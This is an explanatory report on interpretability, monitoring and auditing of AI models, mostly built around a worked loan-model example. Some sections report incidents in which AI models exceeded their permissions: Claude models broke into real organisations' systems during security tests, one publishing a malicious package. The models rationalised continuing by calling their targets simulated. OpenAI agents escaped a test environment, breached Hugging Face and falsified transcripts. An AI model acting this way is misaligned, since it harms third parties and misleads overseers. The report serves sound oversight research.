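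The benchmark compares auditors with and without the tool, but in the two cases from the Opus 4.6 audit, nobody gave the same puzzles to a second team without autoencoders. That team might also have thought of mistranslated training data, just as older models often guessed the published causes in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment.

Anthropic also decides which cases to publish. Suppose its researchers used the tool in 40 investigations, confirmed a cause in four, and published only those four. Readers would see four successes and no failures, even if the tool had misled the researchers in the other 36 investigations. Corroboration can make each published explanation believable, but it doesn't show how often the tool is right.

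### Why Claude models attacked real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, had left the environment connected to the internet.

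Anthropic first described the attacks as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were part of a simulation. In September, it published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and withdrew this explanation. Anthropic now thinks it should not have relied on the models' statements alone to make strong claims about what they believed. The new assessment combines the models' written reasoning with follow-up questions, experiments on edited transcripts, and readings of activations.

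The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model's reasoning generally described the internet as simulated.

Most of the evidence against taking this reasoning at face value was behavioural. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way. Anthropic then restarted the model from the moment before it committed to the PyPI plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its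 sandbox in about 45% of runs, much as before. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when a message said explicitly that the host was on the public internet.

Anthropic also used two tools to compare the model's statements with its activations. The first, the template lens, measures how similar an activation is to the average activation that comes before a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The second tool, an autoencoder, produced descriptions of the activations. These described the environment as real during 44 of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning had described it as simulated.

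Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, but weak evidence that the model was less certain than it wrote. The first result has a control, although the difference is small, while the second has no comparison rate. When the autoencoder described a payment page as real, it may have been reflecting the page, which was real, rather than a belief the model was hiding.

In other descriptions, the model was "building a justification for continuing" when it answered follow-up questions. Such signs of rationalisation appeared consistently across repeated readings in 103 of 2,430 answers. But Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the description may only have summarised the text.

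In the second incident, an internal research model lost contact with its target, tested whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. The model then broke into another organisation's system, but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Anthropic later asked the model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 of 300 answers, the model wrote that it would not but continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of those 210 answers and no reliable sign in answers where the model chose to stop.

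That control is a good idea but may have been too small. Only 15 of the answers that ruled out attacking real targets ended with the model stopping. If those 15 were the comparison and stopping made no difference, a rate of 10 in 210 would still give about a 48% chance that none of them showed a sign of rationalisation.

Editing the model's reasoning had a far larger effect. In new runs that started from the point where it had originally stopped, the model backed away only 5.5% of the time. It backed away every time when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when the statement was that the environment was simulated.

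In the third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. Anthropic tested this explanation by changing what the model saw:

| Added to the transcript | Runs in which the model engaged the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
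| A banner forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The model's behaviour depended on whether it had permission much more than on whether the company was real. This is probably the clearest causal finding in the assessment, and it needed no internal evidence.

Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them, and is less sure how to interpret activations. Activation readings were one reason for its concern about the first two models, alongside stronger evidence from behaviour. Neither kind of evidence led Anthropic to a single root cause in training.

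Investigators may also have no internal evidence. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators, from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Activations recorded at the time would have been a separate source of evidence, though with today's tools they might have been as hard to interpret as those of Mythos 5.

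### From explaining models to monitoring them

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents. One monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated as true the written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in the internal research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. A monitor that reads text should therefore take a model's reasoning into account without assuming it is true.

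Problems like this help explain why Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its aims. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate misbehaviour and a concern that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

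Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is more tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described in May generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying them to every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anyone using them to monitor such transcripts has to choose which tokens to examine, and the blackmail test showed how easily a sample can miss the relevant ones.

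A monitor can be useful without a correct account of the model's mechanism. Its usefulness depends on how often it catches misbehaviour and how often it raises false alarms, under conditions like those in which people rely on it. Developers who move from explanation to monitoring therefore come closer to Durán and Formanek's view that trust should rest on evidence of reliability, although the monitor's evidence comes from inside the model. Training can make internal readings unreliable, so a monitor's record on one version of a model may not carry over to the next.

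Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith, Nanda and colleagues, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures progress by performance on concrete tasks.

Nanda attributes the change largely to the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. In the first half of 2024, the team worked on how well these tools reconstructed a model's activations, and he doubts that it learned much from this. It then began to ask what people could do with them. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler methods such as probes worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

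Nanda's team now tries to choose tasks on which a method can clearly fail. Researchers may follow their curiosity for a while, but after about two weeks they look for an objective task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. Nanda still sees a role for detailed investigation. If a model inserted a security flaw into monitoring code, for example, people would need a rigorous case for why it did so before deciding how to respond, since the model might only have been confused.

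Lindsey expects to need internal evidence more as written reasoning becomes less informative, while Nanda is willing to do without it whenever another method answers the question. Neither thinks researchers need a full explanation of the model to do useful work, although Cammarata at Goodfire is more hopeful that they can get one.

### The role of internal evidence in METR's review

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. In March, METR (2026) examined an unredacted copy of a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In October 2026, it published a review of a broader claim in Anthropic's August risk report, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July.

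METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

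Developers learn what a model can do mostly by giving it tasks, so readings of activations can have played only a secondary part in METR's conclusion. The main reason for reassurance will also weaken as models become more capable. A later report would need better evidence about how a much stronger model tends to behave to reach the same conclusion about it. Internal evidence would have to become considerably more reliable before it could supply much of that evidence.

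## Proposed standards of proof, with a worked case

Reviewers have to decide how much internal evidence is enough before they can give it more weight. Researchers have proposed several standards, most of them in 2026, and an invented case makes them easier to compare. A lender uses a language model to approve or refuse loan applications. The lender's engineers study the model's activations and tell a regulator that refusals depend on applicants' debt and income, not their postcode.

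### Writing a claim that can fail

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that findings about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The lender's claim is too vague to falsify. If someone finds a refusal that changes with the postcode, the engineers can reply that it is a rare exception, or that they meant a different kind of loan.

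"Not on their postcode" could also mean several things:

- The model makes no direct use of the postcode, so changing it alone never changes a decision.
- The model does not infer the area from other details, such as the employer's address, and use that instead.
- Applicants from different areas are equally likely to get a loan.

A model can ignore where people live and still refuse a larger share of applicants in some areas. If debts are too high for 30% of applicants in one area and 15% in another, a model that uses only debt and income will refuse twice the share of applicants in the first. A regulator who cares about equal outcomes therefore needs to see the refusal rates for each area.

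Suppose the engineers mean only that the model neither uses nor infers the area. They could put the claim like this:

> Version 7 of the model refuses an application when named attention heads and neurons detect that monthly debt payments are too high for the applicant's income. The rule "refuse if payments exceed 40% of income" predicts at least 92% of the model's decisions. Changing the postcode and any other details that reveal the area alters fewer than 1 decision in 1,000.

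The engineers also have to fix the decision class, for example complete applications from individuals for unsecured loans of up to £20,000, submitted through the current web form. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a patching score as an average over a particular population of tests, so the same parts can score differently on a different population. If the engineers chose the class after seeing the results, they could leave out the applicants for whom their explanation fails. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, asks researchers to register a prediction before anyone generates the test data, then intervene on the model, with controls, and check whether the finding holds for other kinds of data.

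Mechanistic Validity, an online framework without named authors, requires a verdict to name the part, the task and the model, and to list the kinds of evidence still missing (*Verdict Anatomy*). The lender might write "supported for version 7 and the current form; other loans and later versions unaddressed". Anyone who reads the full verdict could then see that it doesn't cover mortgages.

### What the proposals require

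Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow their standard from econometrics, where authors who claim that one thing causes another normally state the assumptions behind the claim. They want interpretability researchers to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that connects the evidence to the claim.
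3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed.

For activation patching, they list three assumptions: that the circuit includes every route that matters, that the patch does not open a dormant route, and that the metric captures the behaviour in question. A large patching effect does not test the first two.

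Two coders looked for this kind of disclosure in 30 papers and found no dedicated section in any of them. This is weak evidence, because they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would seldom reveal such a section. They also often disagreed about what counted as disclosure, with a kappa of only 0.26. A single coder who searched the main text of ten papers also found no dedicated section, although six of the papers partly discussed their assumptions.

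A paper may lack the new section even though its researchers ran the relevant test. Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating that their circuit includes every route, but Wang and colleagues tested whether it was complete and reported that it was not. In such a study, the new section would mainly make the test easier to find. It would be more useful to researchers who had never considered whether their circuit was complete.

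Lee and colleagues show why a finding must hold outside the data that produced it. A model translating "the doctor" into Spanish has to choose a gender. Suppose that in its training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that activates for them could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and only sentences about female doctors, or men in other jobs, can show which. The lender has the same problem if most applicants with low incomes live in the same few areas. To distinguish income from area, its engineers need applications from well-paid people in poor areas and badly paid people in rich ones.

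Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and find that none meets all three of their criteria. They do not rate ablation and activation patching as separate methods, though these two supply most of the evidence for mechanism claims.

Lan and colleagues want review to continue after publication. On a shared platform, researchers would post failed replications and criticisms, and turn the lessons into guidelines that anyone could propose changes to. Software would trace each claim to its assumptions and notify people following the claim if any of those assumptions turned out to be false.

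They illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. The auditors check the prompts and repeat the patching on new prompts, with similar results. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several supposedly important parts of the model have no effect or the wrong effect, so the study's central claim fails.

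For example, suppose a patch raises the probability of "urgent", the right label, from 10% to 20% and that of "non-urgent" from 20% to 40%, while other words become less likely. The right label's probability has doubled, but the model is still twice as likely to output the wrong one. The lender's engineers would make the same mistake if they measured only the probability of "refuse".

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* sets eight requirements for the whole auditing process. Experts in the model's field of use, such as medicine or lending, define the safety property. Technical auditors find and test the relevant circuits, then translate their explanation into the field's own concepts and estimate how much it covers. Anyone who corrects the model must also verify that the correction lasts and check for side effects. According to the paper, current methods cannot yet find circuits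 automatically at scale, or translate them faithfully while measuring how much the explanation covers.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* grades claims on five levels:

| Level | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, testable claim and at least one measurement, such as a probe's accuracy |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the parts matters more than removing random ones |
| Mechanistically supported | The parts also suffice, and their effect is specific to the behaviour |
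| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree |
| Validated within scope | Each part's job is known, a new numerical prediction has come true, and the mechanism fails outside its stated scope |

The weakest kind of evidence limits the level, so more patching cannot make up for an unreliable measurement. The framework puts Wang and colleagues' original circuit on the second level. The circuit's faithfulness falls below 50% if analysts replace the other heads' outputs with values from randomly chosen inputs instead of averages, which is one reason for caution. The framework's top-level examples are all toy models.

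The proposals would catch different mistakes by the lender:

| Proposal | A mistake it could catch | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu | Nobody checked whether a second route uses the postcode | Whether the stated assumptions are true |
| Lee and colleagues | A neuron that seems to track income really tracks the area | How much evidence is enough |
| Lan and colleagues | A poor metric makes irrelevant parts look important | Who enforces the guidelines |
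| *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* | The explanation covers employees but not the self-employed | How to meet the two requirements that current methods fail |
| Mechanistic Validity | Impressive patching results hide a lack of tests on new applications | Which level a particular decision needs |
| Bugaud | The engineers adjust their prediction after seeing the results | Whether another mechanism predicts the same thing |

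Mahale's filability criterion would put a number on the reproducibility that Lee and colleagues ask for.

### Tests for the five steps

The lender's engineers need evidence for each of the five steps, gathered using the controls that apply to any patching or ablation experiment, before a finding justifies relying on the model.

| Step | Test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
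| The parts are involved | Record their activations for applications in which debt, income and area vary separately | The activations follow the area, or income alone |
| The parts cause the decision | Copy their activations from an application with high debts into one that differs only in having low debts | The model does not move towards refusal, or random parts have as large an effect |
| They suffice across the decision class | Replace the other parts' activations with values from other applications, and report results for each type of applicant | Agreement with the full model falls below the level set in advance for any type |
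| No other route matters | Change the postcode and related details, first in normal runs and then with the named parts held at their original values | Decisions change more often than the claim allows |
| All this holds in the deployed system | Repeat the tests on recent applications, with the weights, instructions and form now in use | The results are clearly worse than in the laboratory |

Holding the named parts fixed can reveal a route that is hidden in normal runs. Suppose a postcode raises the refusal score by 0.5 logits through one route and lowers it by 0.5 through another that includes the named parts. Changing the postcode in a normal run has no effect, but with the named parts fixed, the same change reveals the first route's effect. The two effects might not cancel out for every applicant.

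The engineers should include unusual applications, such as those from people with no income or very large debts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that even when a circuit captures the main mechanism, other parts of the model may handle such cases.

They should also measure how far a new postcode shifts the model's preference for refusal, not just whether the decision changes. Suppose a new postcode can shift the preference by 0.2 logits, but only 3% of applications are within 0.2 logits of the dividing line. In a sample of 1,000, only about 30 decisions could change, but they could measure the shift in all 1,000.

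### What a thousand unseen decisions can show

Suppose the engineers' explanation correctly predicts 940 of 1,000 unseen decisions. The fair comparison is with the best black-box forecast, such as one from a program fitted to the model's past decisions. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, a program of that kind did about as well as one of the better internal tools. Suppose the program in this case correctly predicts 930.

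| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation right | 910 | 30 | 940 |
| Explanation wrong | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Only the 50 cases that one method got right and the other got wrong can show which is better. They split 30 to 20 in favour of the explanation. If the two methods were equally good, each of these cases would be like a coin toss. The expected split would be 25 to 25, with a standard deviation of

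√(50 × ½ × ½) ≈ 3.5.

A score of 30 is only about 1.4 standard deviations above 25. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 20% of the time, so the engineers have no good evidence that their explanation predicts better. If they found the same proportions in 4,000 decisions, the split would be 120 to 80, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

A clear win would not show that the named parts compute the rule about debt and income, because the rule would predict equally well whichever parts computed it. A tie would not refute the mechanism either. A forecast that relies on postcodes can do well on ordinary applications because people in some areas earn less. The engineers would learn more from well-paid applicants in poor areas, for whom the two methods should give different forecasts.

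The engineers should also examine the explanation's 60 errors. Suppose a quarter of all applicants live in the poorest areas. If the errors have nothing to do with where people live, about 15 of the 60 should come from there. If 35 do, the engineers need to find out why. The model might be using the postcode, or more people in those areas might be self-employed and have incomes that are harder to read from the form.

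### Where the claim fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) traces the practice to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car making. Leading AI developers now include it in their safety policies.

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument is that doing so would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation, and that the model lacks at least one of these. The evidence is the model's performance on test tasks.

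*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports how outside reviewers looked for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument. One was based on the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The error caused this damage without anyone hiding it, which suggests that a model may not need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. If so, even an accurate test showing that a model lacks stealth is less reassuring.

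In the lender's safety case, the main claim might be that the lender does not refuse people because of where they live. The mechanism claim, backed by the patching and ablation results, would support one step in the argument. If a separate fraud filter rejected applications from certain postcodes before the model read them, the main claim would be false even if the engineers were right about the model.

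If the mechanism claim were the only support for that step, it would have to rule out every other route by which the area could affect the model's decisions, for every application in the class. Nobody can yet do this for a whole language model. Relying on the claim is easier to justify when it is combined with postcode swaps and a comparison of refusal rates among people with similar finances.

Combining different kinds of evidence helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the internal analysis and the postcode swaps would each miss a real effect 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it only 1% of the time. But if half of each method's failures have the same cause, such as a sample with no rural applicants, both miss it at least 5% of the time. So the engineers should not run both tests on the same 1,000 applications.

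Internal findings can also show where to test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) takes the view that research on why models refuse harmful requests can suggest tests of whether a safeguard will survive new attacks or new versions of a model, but does not certify that the model is safe. If the lender's engineers find a neuron that responds to employers' addresses, they know to vary the address next, even if they don't understand the rest of the circuit.

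### How the stakes change what is enough

Any explanation a person can use has to simplify. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, would ask whether an explanation is true enough for the decision at hand. The lender's 40% rule, which is wrong in 60 of 1,000 cases, may be true enough for choosing what to test. It is less suitable for telling each applicant why the lender turned them down, since it cannot give the right reason for a refusal it failed to predict. This can also be a legal problem. Lan and colleagues cite American guidance that lenders who refuse credit because of a person's spending must identify the particular behaviour that led to the refusal, not give a generic reason.

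The lender could match its evidence to the consequences of being wrong:

| Use of the mechanism claim | If the claim is wrong | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which applications to test | Engineers waste some time | The first two steps |
| Helping to justify automatic refusals, with a right to human review | Some people lose a loan or have to appeal | All five steps, postcode swaps and refusal rates |
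| Replacing postcode tests altogether | Unfair refusals could continue unnoticed | Proof that no other route matters |

Barrett and colleagues note that moving from everyday reliability to the level required in aviation takes far more evidence and rigour. But higher stakes do not always make internal evidence more useful than ordinary tests. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that behavioural tests are often adequate for properties with moderate consequences, such as demographic bias, but not for showing that a model has no hidden objectives. The lender's claim is much closer to the first kind. Anyone can test it by changing a postcode and running the model again, whereas there is no equivalent field to edit when the concern is a hidden objective. Behavioural tests should therefore provide most of the evidence for the lender's claim.

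### Claims that something is absent

The claim "not on postcode" is harder to support than "on debt and income", because the engineers have to show that an influence is absent. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes that a positive result must pass its controls before it counts as evidence that the model uses something. Under its rules, a negative result supports only the verdict "not established", because it covers one intervention, at one place in the model and at one strength. For example, patching the activations at the postcode might have no effect because the model has already copied information about the area to another position.

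The engineers can still set a limit on how large an undetected effect could be. Suppose they change the postcode in 3,000 randomly chosen applications and no decision changes. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 decision in 1,000 depends on such a change. If two decisions changed, they could no longer make that claim, because the 95% upper bound would be about 2.1 in 1,000, even though the observed rate would be below 1 in 1,000.

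They should also check that their internal tests can detect the postcode's influence. They could train a copy of the model so that the postcode affects 1% of its decisions, then give the copy to a team that does not know which version it has. If the team misses the effect, finding nothing in the real model is only weak evidence that the postcode does not affect its decisions.

The forum post *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* argues that claims of impossibility need proof over a limited set of inputs, because sampling cannot establish them. For a single applicant, the lender can come close to such a proof without any internal evidence. If it serves 2,000 postcode districts, it can run the application once with each district and see whether the district affects that decision. It could not test every possible combination of debts, incomes, jobs and addresses this way.

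Deleting the postcode before the model reads the application is the simplest way to rule out its direct use, and no claim about the model's mechanism could offer a better guarantee. The model might still infer the area from other details. If the engineers can use a probe to predict the area from the activations without the postcode, they know that the information is still available, and can vary the remaining details to see whether the model uses it.

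### Checking again after an update

These results all apply to version 7. An update might move the computation to other parts of the model, or add a new route, without changing many decisions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case state how long it remains valid and what observation would invalidate it. The reviewers were particularly concerned because the DeepMind case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers keep working to improve.

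*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) gives a reason not to reuse one version's list of important parts for the next. It compares the ten highest-ranked heads in different checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights. With one ranking method, the average overlap across nine tasks was 0.0058, compared with 0.0053 for randomly chosen heads. The mechanism may have changed, or the ranking may be too noisy to find the same heads twice. The lender could find out which by first repeating the analysis on version 7 to see how much the results vary when the model stays the same.

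Small risks add up over many updates. If each monthly update has an independent 5% chance of making the claim false, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, so a yearly audit would often come too late.

The lender could automate the tests that take less work and run them before releasing each update, starting with the postcode swaps and the predictions on fresh applications. If the model passes, engineers repeat the patching and ablation. If decisions still don't depend on the postcode but the named heads no longer affect them, the lender has to withdraw its claim about the mechanism, though the behavioural evidence still counts.

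Even without new weights, the lender has reason to test again if it changes the model's instructions or adds a question to the form, or if a recession changes who applies. If it rents its model from another company, it might not know about an update. Barrett and colleagues found that companies in this position would benefit from safety cases for the underlying model, which leading developers do not currently provide.

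### Do checklists create false rigour?

A lender could complete every row of these tables and still mislead a regulator. Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Barrett and colleagues see a similar danger for safety cases. A good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system. Now that people have less time and AI can write the documents, a coherent safety case may exist without anyone understanding it.

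Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should set minimum requirements and stay open to revision rather than become doctrine. Nobody should rely on them until researchers have tried them in practice. Passing an audit would increase confidence in a study but would not establish that it is right. Lin and Liu want reviewers to look for real assumptions and for findings that could count against those assumptions. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rejects a single overall score, so that a developer cannot make up for one missing kind of evidence with more of another.

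Barrett and colleagues would also test the person who decides whether to approve the model. Before approving it, the lender's manager might have to predict what it will do with a well-paid applicant from a poor area, explain why, and say what result would change their mind. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests like this but have not yet given them to anyone.

These replies work best for checklist items that a developer can fail. A developer could easily write "We considered other routes" about any model, but "We changed the postcode in 3,000 applications and two decisions changed" gives the regulator a result to check and, here, a reason to reject the claim. Lin and Liu, Lee and colleagues, and Lan and colleagues argue for their standards without testing whether reviewers who use them make fewer mistakes. Researchers could test this by training models with known mechanisms, giving reviewers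 a mix of true and false claims about them, and letting only half the reviewers use the checklist.

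## How outsiders could check a mechanism claim

The lender's engineers could run these tests because they had the model's weights. Regulators usually don't have them, and neither do most outside organisations that evaluate AI models.

### What outside auditors can see today

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of access. White-box access includes everything in grey-box access, which includes everything in black-box access, and outside-the-box access is separate.

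| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do with the lender's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to any input | Swap postcodes and test predictions on new applications |
| Grey-box | Also some of its written reasoning, output probabilities or activations | Measure how far a postcode shifts the preference for refusal |
| White-box | Also all activations, the weights and the architecture | Repeat the ablation and patching, and look for other routes |
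| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, internal documents and logs | Check how the engineers reached their claim and which version is in use |

In January 2026, most evaluators had only black-box access, usually for a few weeks at most. A few, such as METR and Apollo Research, had also seen models' written reasoning and some internal documents. Evaluators rarely, if ever, had access to a model's internals.

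Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor typically spends a few weeks testing several versions of a model, can switch off some safeguards and sees limited non-public information. White-box access begins only at the third level, which they did not think feasible before early 2027. But that level involves several years of oversight of a whole company. Repeating one patching experiment requires much less, since the developer only has to share one model's weights or run the auditor's code on them.

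Access has begun to widen since then. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge in September 2026. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, the startup behind the essay on readable neurons. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners but says the arrangement falls short of employee-level access. Even full access would only let an auditor start work, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

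### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives an idea of what outsiders can obtain after a serious incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

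- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they hid their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the benchmark they were attempting had contributed to their behaviour.

The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. None of the questions required an account of the models' internals, and the researchers could not have tested one on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either.

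Auditors could check whether the data they receive is complete, as the researchers did with OpenAI's transcripts. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and added a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. The researchers then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor could check a lender's sample of decisions in the same way, by collecting refusal letters from applicants and looking for those cases in the sample.

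OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. In return, the researchers could state on the front page whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, except where noted in the text.

### What an auditor gains from more access

Developers resist giving auditors more access, so it matters how much an auditor could do without it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho measured this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model the auditor could access, starting with its output and moving back through its layers. They also varied the number of queries and the auditor's computing power, measured by the size of its network.

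One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The models were 1,650 small classifiers. A larger auditing network reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the network was large enough. Internal access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This is unsurprising, because a fairness gap is a fact about outputs. Suppose a lender refuses about half of all applicants. With 50 applicants from each of two areas, the estimated difference in refusal rates has a standard error of

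√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10,

or 10 percentage points. With 5,000 from each area it falls to 1 point, without anyone looking inside the model.

Access mattered much more for detecting manipulated answers. Here a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a similar input, for which the model had made the opposite decision with about the same confidence. Goyal, Cen and Ho scored the auditor by the probability that it rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

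An auditor that saw only the decisions scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries it made. Seeing the number behind each decision added 0.08 on average, and seeing the layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it kept information about the input that later layers had lost. Making more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

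The simulated developer handed over genuine activations from the wrong input. A more determined developer could also alter the activations, so an auditor who relies on internal evidence also needs to know that the evidence really came from the model.

The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the layer nearest the output raised an auditor's score by 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. An auditor with that layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

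These auditors had learned from models instructed to lie about simple facts, and they did much worse on other kinds of lie, such as pretending not to know something after the user had mentioned a harmful aim. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the scores for two of the models were close to 0.5, and seeing the hidden layers made the auditors slightly worse. Goyal, Cen and Ho suggest that the extra information led the auditors to learn details specific to the lies in their training data.

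More data can therefore replace internal access for some questions. The lender's regulator could use it to find out whether refusals depend on the postcode, but not whether the named heads produce the refusals, because a model that used other parts could make identical decisions. All the auditors in these experiments only read activations, so the results do not show how much access an auditor needs for patching or ablation. An auditor cannot do either from a recording, because both involve changing activations.

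### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to compile technical documentation. Mahale quotes the 2026 amended text of the passages closest to a mechanism claim. The table also includes California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most capable models.

| Provision | What it requires | Would a mechanism claim satisfy it? |
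|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex IV, point 2(b) | A description of the system's "general logic" and that of its algorithms | It could form part of the description, but a provider can describe the logic without one |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV, point 2(e) | An assessment of the technical measures people need to interpret the outputs | Only if it helps the people who oversee the system |
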